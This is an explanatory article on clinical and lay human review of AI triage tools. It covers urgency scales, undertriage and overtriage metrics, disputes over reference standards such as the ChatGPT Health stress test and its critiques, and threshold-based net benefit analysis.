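# Clinical expertise in human review of medical AI triage tools

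## Triage, AI triage tools and the people who review them

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Emergency departments do it at the front desk, advice lines by telephone, and general practices increasingly through online forms. Triage is different from diagnosis. In general practice, as Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues explain in *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026), triage sends a patient to self-care, a routine review, an urgent appointment or an emergency service, and a nurse can choose correctly among these without knowing what is wrong with the patient.

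AI triage tools now do part of this work. They take in information about a patient and recommend how urgently that patient needs care, where to get it, or both. For example, Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its sites (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In the pilot, the agent cut the share of calls going straight to a triage nurse by nearly two-thirds. Health services generally expect someone to check what such tools recommend. The reviewer may be an emergency nurse, but may also be a call handler, a graduate student scoring transcripts or a member of a committee.

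### One patient, three decisions

Suppose a 61-year-old man in England wakes with a tight chest and, when it hasn't passed after an hour, calls NHS 111, a free 24-hour advice line. A health adviser without a clinical qualification usually answers and reads out questions from a program called NHS Pathways. The questions cover the most dangerous problems first. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, the adviser starts with consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, and a few conditions, such as heart attack, that callers often identify correctly themselves. If the answers are serious enough, they trigger an ambulance and the questions stop. Suppose this man's answers are not, and the adviser tells him to go to an emergency department. The adviser has then decided where he should go and how soon without seeing him.

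A triage nurse at the emergency department desk must instead decide how soon he should be seen compared with the other patients there. The nurse can look at his colour, watch him breathe, feel his pulse and take his blood pressure. *Evaluation of the Manchester triage system for patients with acute coronary syndrome* (Kiblboeck, Steinrueck and colleagues, 2020) recommends a heart tracing (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) within ten minutes of first contact for every patient with a suspected heart attack or a related emergency, whatever urgency level the nurse has assigned.

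No bed is free, so he sits in the waiting room, where triage continues. A recommendation that was right at first may be wrong half an hour later, because his condition can change. If he turns grey or the pain spreads to his jaw, the nurse can move him to a more urgent level.

### The five-level scales

Nurses in most emergency departments record urgency on a scale with five levels. In the United States the usual one is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which 94% of emergency departments use, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through four decision points in order:

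- **Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention?** If so, the level is 1.
- **Is this a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress?** If so, the level is normally 2.
- **How many kinds of resource will the patient need?** Many means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. All blood tests together count as one resource; a blood test and an X-ray count as two.
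- **Are the vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level) dangerous?** If so, the nurse reconsiders and may choose a more urgent level.

The nurse assigns the man with chest pain a level without counting resources. He is level 1 if his blood pressure has collapsed and he needs immediate treatment, and level 2 if he is stable but a blocked heart artery could be causing his pain. The Emergency Nurses Association accepts that some level 2 patients will wait in a crowded department, though they should not, and warns nurses against choosing a less urgent level because the beds are full.

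In the Manchester Triage System, which a British group developed in 1994, the nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts based on the patient's main complaint, such as chest pain, and looks for signs that indicate a level. Each level has a maximum wait. In the British version these are zero, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes, while Kiblboeck and colleagues give 30, 90 and 120 minutes for the three least urgent levels in the German version. The ESI sets no waiting times, so an ESI level 2 records only a judgement of risk. A Manchester level 2 also sets a deadline, and anyone reviewing the department afterwards can check whether staff met it.

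### Undertriage, overtriage, sensitivity and specificity

Calling a triage recommendation wrong requires comparing it with a reference standard, which might be the level an experienced nurse chose or what happened to the patient later. Clinicians do not always agree on the reference standard. Undertriage means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard, which can delay treatment for a very sick person. Overtriage means assigning a more urgent level, which uses staff and beds that others need.

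The counts below are invented and describe 200 patients with chest pain. Levels 1 and 2 are classed as "urgent" and levels 3 to 5 as "not urgent".

| | Urgent by the reference standard | Not urgent by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool recommends urgent** | 34 | 40 (overtriage) | 74 |
| **Tool recommends not urgent** | 6 (undertriage) | 120 | 126 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

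Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients whom the tool marks as urgent, here 34 out of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it marks as non-urgent, here 120 out of 160, or 75%. Neither figure means much alone, because a tool that marked all 200 patients as urgent would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero. The same would be true of a human reviewer who upgraded everybody to be safe.

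The same table shows how a reviewer can check every recommendation and still add little. Suppose a nurse catches four of the six undertriaged patients but wrongly downgrades three of the 34 whom the tool triaged correctly. Sensitivity then rises only from 34 out of 40 to 35 out of 40.

Published undertriage figures depend on how they are calculated. The six undertriaged patients in the table are 3% of all patients but 15% of the urgent ones, and either figure is reasonable to report. Reducing five levels to two also hides errors, since a level 1 patient who is assigned level 2 counts here as correct. Some researchers accept small errors in one direction. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) compared two triage tools for patients and counted a recommendation as acceptable if it matched the reference level or was one level more urgent.

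### What goes into the tools and what comes out

The oldest kind of tool is the rule-based symptom checker, which asks fixed questions and recommends a type of care and a time frame for getting it. People wrote the rules, so the same answers always lead to the same result, and a reviewer can in principle find the question where a call went wrong. NHS 111 online uses the same algorithm as the telephone line. The NHS says the online service covers about 120 topics, does not give a diagnosis and handles one symptom at a time. A patient with both chest tightness and an upset stomach has to choose the symptom that bothers him more.

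NHS Pathways is a fixed set of rules, which many people would not call AI, but it matters here because of its scale. Staff without clinical qualifications use it to handle over 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Few other services offer as much experience of non-clinicians working with triage software. The label "AI" can also be misleading for online consultations. General practices in England received 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from about 2.7 million two years earlier, but Alamoudi and colleagues point out that not all the systems behind these requests use AI.

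Risk models are built for the emergency department. They take vital signs, age, the main complaint and past health records, and usually produce a probability, for instance that the patient will need intensive care. The hospital must choose the probability at which staff should act. Lowering this threshold raises sensitivity but also increases overtriage. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, identify the opacity of these models as a barrier to their use, because a nurse who sees only a number has little basis for questioning it. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, distinguish tools that estimate risk in hospital from those that assess patients remotely and direct them to care.

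Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, read and write ordinary language. The two tools that Heerschap and colleagues compared each give three outputs: a likely diagnosis with alternatives, advice for the patient on where to seek care, and a structured summary for staff with a predicted ESI level. In one tool, an LLM does everything. In the other, a statistical model predicts the level from age, sex, two past conditions, the main complaint and yes-or-no symptoms, while an LLM phrases the questions and writes the text. A nurse could not tell from the prose of the summaries how either level was produced. Unlike the nurse at the desk, neither tool had vital signs or could see the patient.

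Free text also makes these tools harder to assess. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, notes that lay people increasingly ask LLMs for triage advice and that the answers vary in form. As an alternative, Bontrup tested a "decision model", which assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories.

### Three review tasks

"Human review" of a triage tool can mean three quite different jobs.

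Case review means checking one recommendation before or while it affects a patient. The nurse at the desk has the fullest view, with the patient in front of them and the software's output on a screen, but has little time. If an ECG is due within ten minutes, every minute the nurse spends weighing the software's suggestion comes out of those ten. The nurse can change this patient's triage level. In *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care*, nurses used a computerised version of the scale and could overrule any category they disagreed with. Nurses can also change an ESI level until a doctor or other provider has evaluated the patient, as long as they document what changed and why. These changes don't alter the tool, which will give the next similar patient the same recommendation.

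Triage software sometimes checks a decision the nurse has already made. UMass Memorial, a hospital group in Massachusetts, runs a triage tool called KATE in seven emergency departments. On its first day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*, KATE flagged a discrepancy in a patient's triage and the nurse corrected the level immediately. Reconsidering a decision after a flag is a different mental task from reviewing a suggestion that arrives before the nurse has formed a view. In either case, the nurse may follow the software despite evidence that it is wrong, an error known as automation bias.

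Case review by telephone is narrower. The health adviser hears a voice and sees a question with its possible answers, while the caller waits on the line. The adviser chooses the pathway that fits the main symptom, records the answers and can ask a clinician for help or hand over the call. Only clinicians may depart from the algorithm. *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) describes nurses and paramedics on the line who may combine the algorithm's guidance with their own knowledge and recommend something else. NHS Pathways also has a module, open only to trained clinicians, for validating calls that an adviser has already assessed. The clinician starts from the adviser's record and may speak to the caller by transfer or in a later callback.

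Output rating means scoring a sample of a tool's answers to judge the tool's quality. Heerschap and colleagues had two critical care clinicians rate both tools on 40 written cases from a database of past hospital records. The clinicians scored each output from 1 to 6 on 13 qualities, including diagnostic accuracy and the appropriateness of the care advice. Two non-clinicians scored only the six qualities that concern the conversation with the patient, such as clarity and trust. Where two raters differed by three points or more, the researchers settled on a consensus score.

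Raters like these read text and don't see the patient. They can spend an hour on a case because the real patient's care ended years ago. Their scores can affect care only if someone acts on them, for example if a developer rewrites the questions or a hospital refuses the tool.

Tool approval means deciding whether a tool may be used, where, and under what conditions. The reviewers, often a committee, see test results, descriptions of the tool and perhaps reports of past incidents, but rarely live cases. They have weeks or months to decide, though patients keep arriving in the meantime if the tool is already in use. They have much broader powers than other reviewers, because they can restrict a tool to adults, require a nurse to confirm each level, or withdraw it. A National Clinical Governance Group with members from the medical royal colleges oversees NHS Pathways. The system is also a medical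 device, as NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device* sets out, and so carries legal duties.

### The kinds of reviewer

A lay reviewer has no clinical training and does not work in health care. The non-clinicians in the study by Heerschap and colleagues come close to this definition. They were young, healthy graduate students, which the researchers acknowledge makes them poor stand-ins for the people likely to use such a tool. Patients often become lay reviewers without anyone planning it, because symptom checkers frequently give advice that no clinician reviews. A patient with a tight chest may be the only person in a position to question that advice.

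Non-clinical staff work in a health service without a clinical qualification, but they do receive training. Practice Plus Group (2025), a company that runs NHS 111 services, gives new health advisers a six-week course on NHS Pathways that includes ambulance scenarios and callers with mental health needs. Advisers must pass two written assessments and then call audits, in which they role-play with a trainer. The course prepares them to run the system safely, but it is far less training than nurses or doctors receive.

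Clinicians also differ in their triage training and experience. A triage-trained clinician is a nurse or doctor trained in the scale in use. The Emergency Nurses Association intends the ESI for nurses with experience of both emergency nursing and triage, and holds that courses only partly make up for missing clinical experience. Heerschap and colleagues acknowledge that their critical care raters, unlike emergency nurses, do not normally apply the ESI, so they added a second review by two emergency physicians.

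Any of these clinicians may also be an embedded clinician, meaning one with a standing role in running, checking or governing the tool. The term refers to the person's job, not their level of skill. A cardiologist on a hospital's AI committee will know far more about the chest pain patient's heart than the nurse at the desk, but may never have had to rank him against a feverish baby and a woman with a head injury when only one bed is free.

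## How the correct urgency level is decided

A reviewer needs a reference standard to score a triage tool, but no definitive one exists. For a man with chest pain, the standard could be the urgency level the triage nurse chose, the level several doctors later chose from his notes, or what happened to him afterwards, such as whether he needed intensive care. These standards can disagree, and each has different flaws.

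### The nurse, the panel and the outcome

The nurse's level is the easiest to get, because the nurse already records it, and it comes from someone who saw the patient. But using it as the correct answer means that every disagreement counts as the tool's error. If the nurse misses a heart attack and the tool catches it, the tool's answer counts as overtriage. The comparison can also be unfair because the nurse may have had a pulse and a blood pressure that the tool never received.

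A panel of doctors can review exactly the information the tool had, and using several doctors reduces the effect of one doctor's mistake, but their opinions must be combined into one urgency level. Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested a symptom app made by the health technology company Verily on 772 synthetic cases. Five doctors reviewed each case. The most common answer was taken as correct, and ties went to the more urgent level. The app undertriaged 6.9% of urgent cases under this rule, 5.6% when ties went to the less urgent level, and 1.0% among cases where all five doctors agreed. Verily had set a limit of 5% in advance, so the app failed under both tie rules and would have passed only on the unanimous cases. The doctors were unanimous on only 409 of the 770 cases they could classify, and good advice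 is most useful to patients in the other 361.

Later outcomes depend on treatment as well as on urgency, although they look more objective. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and go home the same evening. If hospital admission is the standard, that patient counts as not urgent, while a frail man admitted because nobody can look after him at home counts as urgent. Admission to intensive care is a stricter standard, but it misses patients who avoided intensive care because they were treated quickly, and it includes patients who were stable at triage and deteriorated hours later for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

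The tool's advice can also change the outcome. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study of a COVID-19 self-triage tool, in which researchers checked which patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of the patients the tool classed as emergencies, 53% did not go. Some may have been well enough to stay at home and others may have ignored good advice, but the attendance records don't show which. By this measure, a very sick patient who followed bad advice to stay at home would count as correctly triaged.

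### How often clinicians agree

A panel's decision is less reliable when its members disagree. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) measured clinicians' agreement on psychiatric cases in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They used an LLM to write 112 vignettes (short case descriptions), each meant to fit one of four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment. A consultant psychiatrist checked them all. Fifty clinicians then chose levels from these written descriptions, with five to eight rating each vignette. On average, two clinicians rating the same vignette chose the same level 63.1% of the time.

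A percentage like this is hard to read alone, because people who guess also agree sometimes. Suppose two nurses each call 20 of 100 patients urgent and agree about 80 of the 100. Had they picked their 20 at random, they would still have agreed about 68, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

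For the two nurses, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Cohen's kappa works for two raters, so Weilnhammer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups. They got 0.502, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This kappa and the raw agreement rate imply that chance agreement was about 26%, close to the 25% expected if clinicians used four levels equally often.

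A simple model shows what this does to a tool's score. Suppose every case lies between two neighbouring levels, and each clinician independently picks the consensus level with probability p and the other level with probability 1 − p. Two clinicians agree if both pick the consensus level or both pick the other one, so:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.631

This gives p of about 0.76. A perfect tool that always recommends the consensus level would therefore appear right only 76% of the time when scored against one clinician, and all of its apparent errors would be the clinician's. If some cases are harder than others, the score drops further, reaching 63% in the extreme case where clinicians are unanimous about some patients and evenly split over the rest. Under the original assumptions, the majority view of a larger panel would match the consensus level more often, about 85% of the time with three clinicians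 and about 90% with five.

To handle disagreement, Weilnhammer and colleagues called a vignette "clear" if at least 75% of its ratings fell on one level, and "edge" if it was not clear but all its ratings, except at most one, fell on the same two neighbouring levels. They compared the chatbots with clinicians on the 62 clear and 48 edge vignettes, leaving out the remaining two. A chatbot had to match the level of a clear vignette but could choose either of the two levels for an edge vignette. This seems fairer than forcing a single answer, though it would not penalise a chatbot that always chose the less urgent of the two. The choice of standard also changed the main safety result a little. The 15 chatbots undertriaged 5.5% of emergencies by the levels the researchers had set in advance, and 8.1% by the clinicians' clear ratings.

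Board-certified emergency physicians also disagree about urgency, so the problem is not limited to psychiatry, where there is no blood test for risk, or to mixed groups of raters. Twenty of these physicians rated patient messages, online posts and vignettes on a four-level scale for the test set in *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), with five physicians per case. *AcuityBench* set aside 217 of the 667 rated cases as ambiguous because the physicians disagreed, and agreement on those cases was barely above chance. One physician later reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six.

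Physicians agree more often on coarser questions. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Individual physicians matched the three-physician majority 90.5% of the time. However, each physician's own vote appears to have counted towards the majority, which would raise this rate. If so, the three physicians split on more than a quarter of the decisions.

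### How definitions change the undertriage rate

Researchers who agree on a reference standard must still decide which departures from it count as undertriage. The October 2026 primary care review by Alamoudi and colleagues shows how much this decision matters. The reviewers looked for studies of AI triage with real patients and found four, all of rule-based tools.

| Study | Reference standard | What counted as undertriage | Rate |
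|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment | Any level less urgent than the nurse's | 17.2% (151 of 877) |
| United States | Emergency department visit within 48 hours | Non-emergency advice to a patient who then went | 12.5% (2 of 16) |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice | "Don't call a doctor" when the nurse advised calling | 11% (14 of 126) |
| Canada | Doctor's assessment | A missed urgent case with potential for harm | 2% (9 of 581) |

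The Finnish and Canadian results are almost the same when unsafe recommendations are defined similarly, so the gap between them doesn't mean the Canadian tool was eight times safer. The Finnish researchers counted most of the 151 undertriaged patients as safe because the tool had still sent them somewhere suitable. By this definition, which is closer to the Canadian one, 97.6% of the tool's 877 recommendations were safe and only 21 (2.4%) were unsafe. The researchers reviewed those 21 cases individually and found that none had compromised the patient's safety.

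The denominators differ too. The American rate covers only the 16 patients who went to the emergency department, so one more missed patient would have raised it by six percentage points. The other three rates cover everyone in the comparison, urgent or not.

Alamoudi and colleagues counted the Finnish, Canadian and Dutch results the same way, asking only whether the tool sent the patient to a professional or left them to look after themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled undertriage rate narrowed from 0–92% to 0.8–33%. Different definitions explained a good part of the spread, but the remaining range is too wide to be much use to a hospital. None of the four studies assessed harm to patients.

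### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known dispute over a triage standard concerns ChatGPT Health, a health advice feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. Headlines followed, such as Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*.

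The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version included measurements such as vital signs and blood tests, and the other gave only symptoms and history. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for a total of 960 conversations, changing the patient's race and gender and sometimes adding a remark or an obstacle. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives the examples of somebody playing down the symptoms and a patient without insurance or transport.

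The answer format was strict. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, state its confidence, and choose one letter:

- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

If it would normally have asked a question first, it had to choose a letter anyway.

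Three physicians who co-wrote the study independently used published guidelines to set the correct levels, then reached a consensus. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.90, far above the psychiatric panel's 0.502. This was probably partly because they worked from the same guidelines, which Ramaswamy had gathered for each scenario, and could choose two neighbouring levels when both seemed reasonable. Half the vignettes ended up with one correct level and half with two.

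A supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, gives the reasoning for the level chosen in each scenario. In one, a 45-year-old's arm has gone numb twice in a week, for about 15 minutes each time, which could be a warning of a stroke. The physicians accepted C or D because the right answer depends on whether a specialist clinic can see the patient by the next day. The correct level can therefore depend on local services that the patient's description doesn't mention. For a 62-year-old man who has had chest pressure when walking uphill for a week, they accepted only C. Their reasons include a normal blood test for heart damage and an unchanged ECG. The symptoms-only version of this scenario omits both results but keeps C as the correct level.

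ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale. It overtriaged in 65% of its responses for patients who could safely stay at home, and undertriaged in 33 of its 64 responses for emergencies. Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, which described either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 undertriage errors.

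The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen was slightly low, blood carbon dioxide was raised, and peak flow (the fastest rate of breathing out) was well below the patient's best. The physicians took this pattern to mean that the patient's breathing could soon fail. ChatGPT Health's responses often mentioned the danger signs but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

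Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but there were too few errors to rule out an effect. The added remarks changed the recommendation more often when two levels were acceptable, in 13% of responses compared with 3% without a remark. ChatGPT Health was also meant to show a crisis-line message to people at risk of suicide. For one patient who had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that included them.

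### What the peer reviewers objected to

The anonymous reviewers anticipated much of the later argument in the peer review file, which *Nature Medicine* published. One pointed out that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what real users type. Another objected that a headline about missed emergencies was based on four vignettes and that the prompts did not look like a patient's question. This reviewer added that ChatGPT Health might hedge if it could answer freely, and suggested letting it do so and then sorting its answers into urgency levels.

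Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format makes results reproducible and leaves less room for interpretation. They added the forced choice to their list of limitations and agreed to describe the work as a stress test. They didn't try another prompt, but they did test four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The reviewer concluded that it handled emergencies better than the first results suggested. Pooling both sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. The pooled figure still isn't the true error rate, because it depends on how many easy and difficult emergencies the researchers include.

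The same reviewer doubted that the 960 conversations counted as 960 separate tests, since most of the variations made little difference. The objection is fair because we can learn a lot about one asthma patient from sixteen near-copies, but little about emergencies in general.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that real users would probably get no better results, because the vignettes were complete and well organised. Their ketoacidosis data do not fit this argument well. ChatGPT Health made all five errors on the version with blood results and none on the version with only symptoms.

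### The reply from Macquarie University

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Australia then tested the effect of question format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models scored 6.4 percentage points higher when the question read like a patient's message than when they had to follow exam-style rules. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

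They withdrew that conclusion after a second, better experiment. They ran the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes through six leading models, varying the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. Two other LLMs read the free-text answers and assigned each a letter. The table gives the share of all answers that were correct and the undertriage rate on the four emergency vignettes.

| | Model chooses a letter | Model answers in free text |
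|---|---|---|
| **Original wording** | 81.8% correct; 17% of emergencies undertriaged | 80.6% correct; 35% undertriaged |
| **Patient-style wording** | 84.4% correct; 21% undertriaged | 78.7% correct; 50% undertriaged |

So undertriage of the same emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. In this experiment, forcing the models to answer with a letter made them look safer. That doesn't fit the simplest criticism of the Mount Sinai study, which is that forcing a letter made the models look dangerous.

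When the models were given the ketoacidosis symptoms without blood results and answered in free text, they typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The two LLMs scoring the answers were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they usually marked this advice as C. Every undertriaged free-text answer was marked C. The scale has no level for "today" between going now and going within 24 to 48 hours.

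Linzmayer and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 models and many more cases. Every model undertriaged more in conversation than in multiple choice. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate at multiple choice, undertriaged 7% of cases in that format and 26% in conversation. A common failure was to open with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and list the reasons to seek emergency care further down. A frightened patient may stop reading before the list, although the response could be defended as a reasonable conditional plan. Format affects overall accuracy less consistently. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, found that multiple choice helped some openly available models and hurt a smaller one, whose accuracy recovered when they shuffled which letter stood for which level.

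This explains less of the original 52% than it might seem. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a programming interface, but not ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5-mini according to the Mount Sinai team's log. They also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the four emergencies, so its other 32 errors came from variants they did not run. They also note that each format produces a new answer. A change in score can therefore mean that the model gave different advice, or that the judges scored similar advice differently.

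Their stronger objection concerns the reference standard. A clinician who audited a sample of the answers did not accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. On the 15 most contested answers, this clinician chose a level within the Mount Sinai range less than half the time. If the asthma vignettes had allowed either C or D, as the possible warning stroke did, ketoacidosis would have been the only clear emergency left, and ChatGPT Health's undertriage rate would have been 5 out of 32, or 16%. One clinician's review of a small sample chosen for its difficulty shows that the asthma label is open to dispute, but it is not enough to overturn it.

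### What a non-clinician would need to judge the dispute

A careful reader without medical training can follow much of this argument. They can find out that the 52% came from two conditions, that one of them supplied most of the errors, and that "get seen today" had no letter of its own. They can also notice that the researchers removed the asthma patient's measurements from one version and kept the level at D, although those measurements were part of the case for D.

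The reader cannot work out whether that patient could safely wait until tomorrow. Reading the guidelines would help, but somebody has to judge whether this patient fits them, and how much weight to give the ability to speak in full sentences against a raised carbon dioxide level. A non-clinician would need ratings from several triage-trained clinicians who belonged to neither team and had not seen the official level. These clinicians would have to rate the versions with and without measurements separately and give their reasons. The researchers would have to publish the full spread of answers, because the majority answer alone would not show whether five clinicians all agreed or split three to two.

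Nobody has published such ratings for the asthma case. The AcuityBench panel of 20 emergency physicians could have supplied them, but Linzmayer and colleagues copied the urgency levels for the Mount Sinai vignettes into their test set without asking the panel to rate those vignettes. Anyone who scores a new model on AcuityBench is therefore still using the disputed urgency level for the asthma case.

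A non-clinician would also need to see what happens after the first reply. When a model tells a patient to check their ketones, the patient normally replies with the reading, and the advice changes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only the final recommendation. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including their own work.

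## Undertriage, overtriage and time in acute care

Even when clinicians agree on a patient's correct urgency level, a tool's total number of errors is a poor measure of its safety, because undertriage and overtriage harm different people in different ways. If the man with chest pain has a blocked heart artery and the tool assigns him level 3, he is the one harmed, because heart muscle dies while he waits and later treatment won't restore it.

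Overtriage mostly harms other patients, because a bed, a nurse and an ECG machine used for someone with a pulled muscle are unavailable to anyone else. It can also harm the overtriaged patient. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) lists unnecessary tests and bills that arrive weeks later, along with longer waits for everyone else.

Ordinary triage already assigns too much urgency far more often than too little. Basu reports a Kaiser Permanente audit that compared the ESI level of 5.3 million adult visits with what each visit turned out to require. The level was too urgent in 28.9% of visits and not urgent enough in 3.3% (176,131 visits), or about nine overtriaged patients for each undertriaged one. This ratio doesn't measure how many false alarms nurses would accept to avoid missing one patient, because much of the overtriage may be unavoidable with what a nurse can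 see at the desk. That tradeoff is visible only in what happens to borderline patients.

### How crowding turns overtriage into harm

Overtriage at the emergency department desk moves one patient ahead of others without adding to the number of patients, and the harm depends on how many beds are free.

Suppose one bed comes free every 15 minutes and staff take level 2 patients in order of arrival. The man with chest pain is correctly at level 2 and has one other level 2 patient ahead of him, so he gets the second bed, after 30 minutes. If the tool has also put three earlier arrivals at level 2 who belonged at level 3, he gets the fifth bed, after 75 minutes. His level is still correct, but he waits as if the tool had undertriaged him. If six beds were empty, the same three errors would not delay him.

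Overtriage by telephone adds patients, because callers wrongly sent to hospital take up ambulances or places in the queue that they don't need.

Evidence is mixed on how much harm emergency department crowding does. In Finland, Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues (2023), in *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients*, found more deaths during crowding among non-critical patients, whom staff could most easily leave waiting. But *Emergency department crowding and mortality in 14 Swedish emergency departments*, which covered 41,737 deaths, found almost no link. After adjustment, the death rate within 30 days was 1% higher in the most crowded conditions than in the least crowded, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% lower to 5% higher. Death rates don't capture all the harm, though, because a delay can do lasting damage without killing the patient. The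 review *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality* cites studies in which crowding delayed treatment for heart attacks and pneumonia.

The same review identifies boarding, in which admitted patients stay in the emergency department because the wards have no beds, as the main cause of crowding. Unnecessary visits contribute less. A hospital therefore can't expect to end crowding by reducing overtriage, but each overtriaged patient does more harm when the department is crowded.

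### Net benefit and the threshold

A tool that estimates the probability of critical illness needs a threshold, t, above which staff escalate the patient. The choice of t implies how many false alarms count as much as one missed patient. If a hospital sets t at 10%, then of ten patients exactly at the threshold, one is critically ill and nine are not. If staff are undecided about whether to escalate these ten, they must think that finding the one is worth nine false alarms. In general, one missed patient counts as (1 − t)/t false alarms, so a ratio of ten to one corresponds to a threshold of one in eleven, or about 9%, not 10%.

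Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put both errors into one number. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives it as:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) is the number of critical patients the tool escalates, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and n is the total number of patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as escalating seven critical patients in every 100 with no false alarms.

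For example, in the invented table of 200 chest pain patients near the start, the tool correctly marked 34 as urgent and raised 40 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 34/200 − (40/200) × 1/9, or 0.148. Calling all 200 patients urgent gives 40/200 − (160/200) × 1/9, or 0.111, and calling nobody urgent gives zero. So the tool is worth using at this threshold.

Treating every patient with chest pain as urgent would catch the six patients the tool missed but add 120 false alarms, or 20 for each additional patient found. A hospital that considers a missed patient worse than 20 false alarms (a threshold below about 4.8%) would do better to treat every chest pain as urgent than to use the tool.

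### Thresholds that nobody chose

A chatbot's triage advice implies a tradeoff between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals, even if its developer never set one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the Mount Sinai vignettes to work out this tradeoff for six models, each at three reasoning settings. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a triage recommendation. A model that refers patients once its own estimate passes 10% acts as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. These implied ratios differed widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

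ChatGPT Health was an outlier. In the original test, it caught 48% of emergencies and raised false alarms for about 10% of other patients. The models Yamin and colleagues compared it with caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. It caught about 1.5 times as many emergencies as before, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

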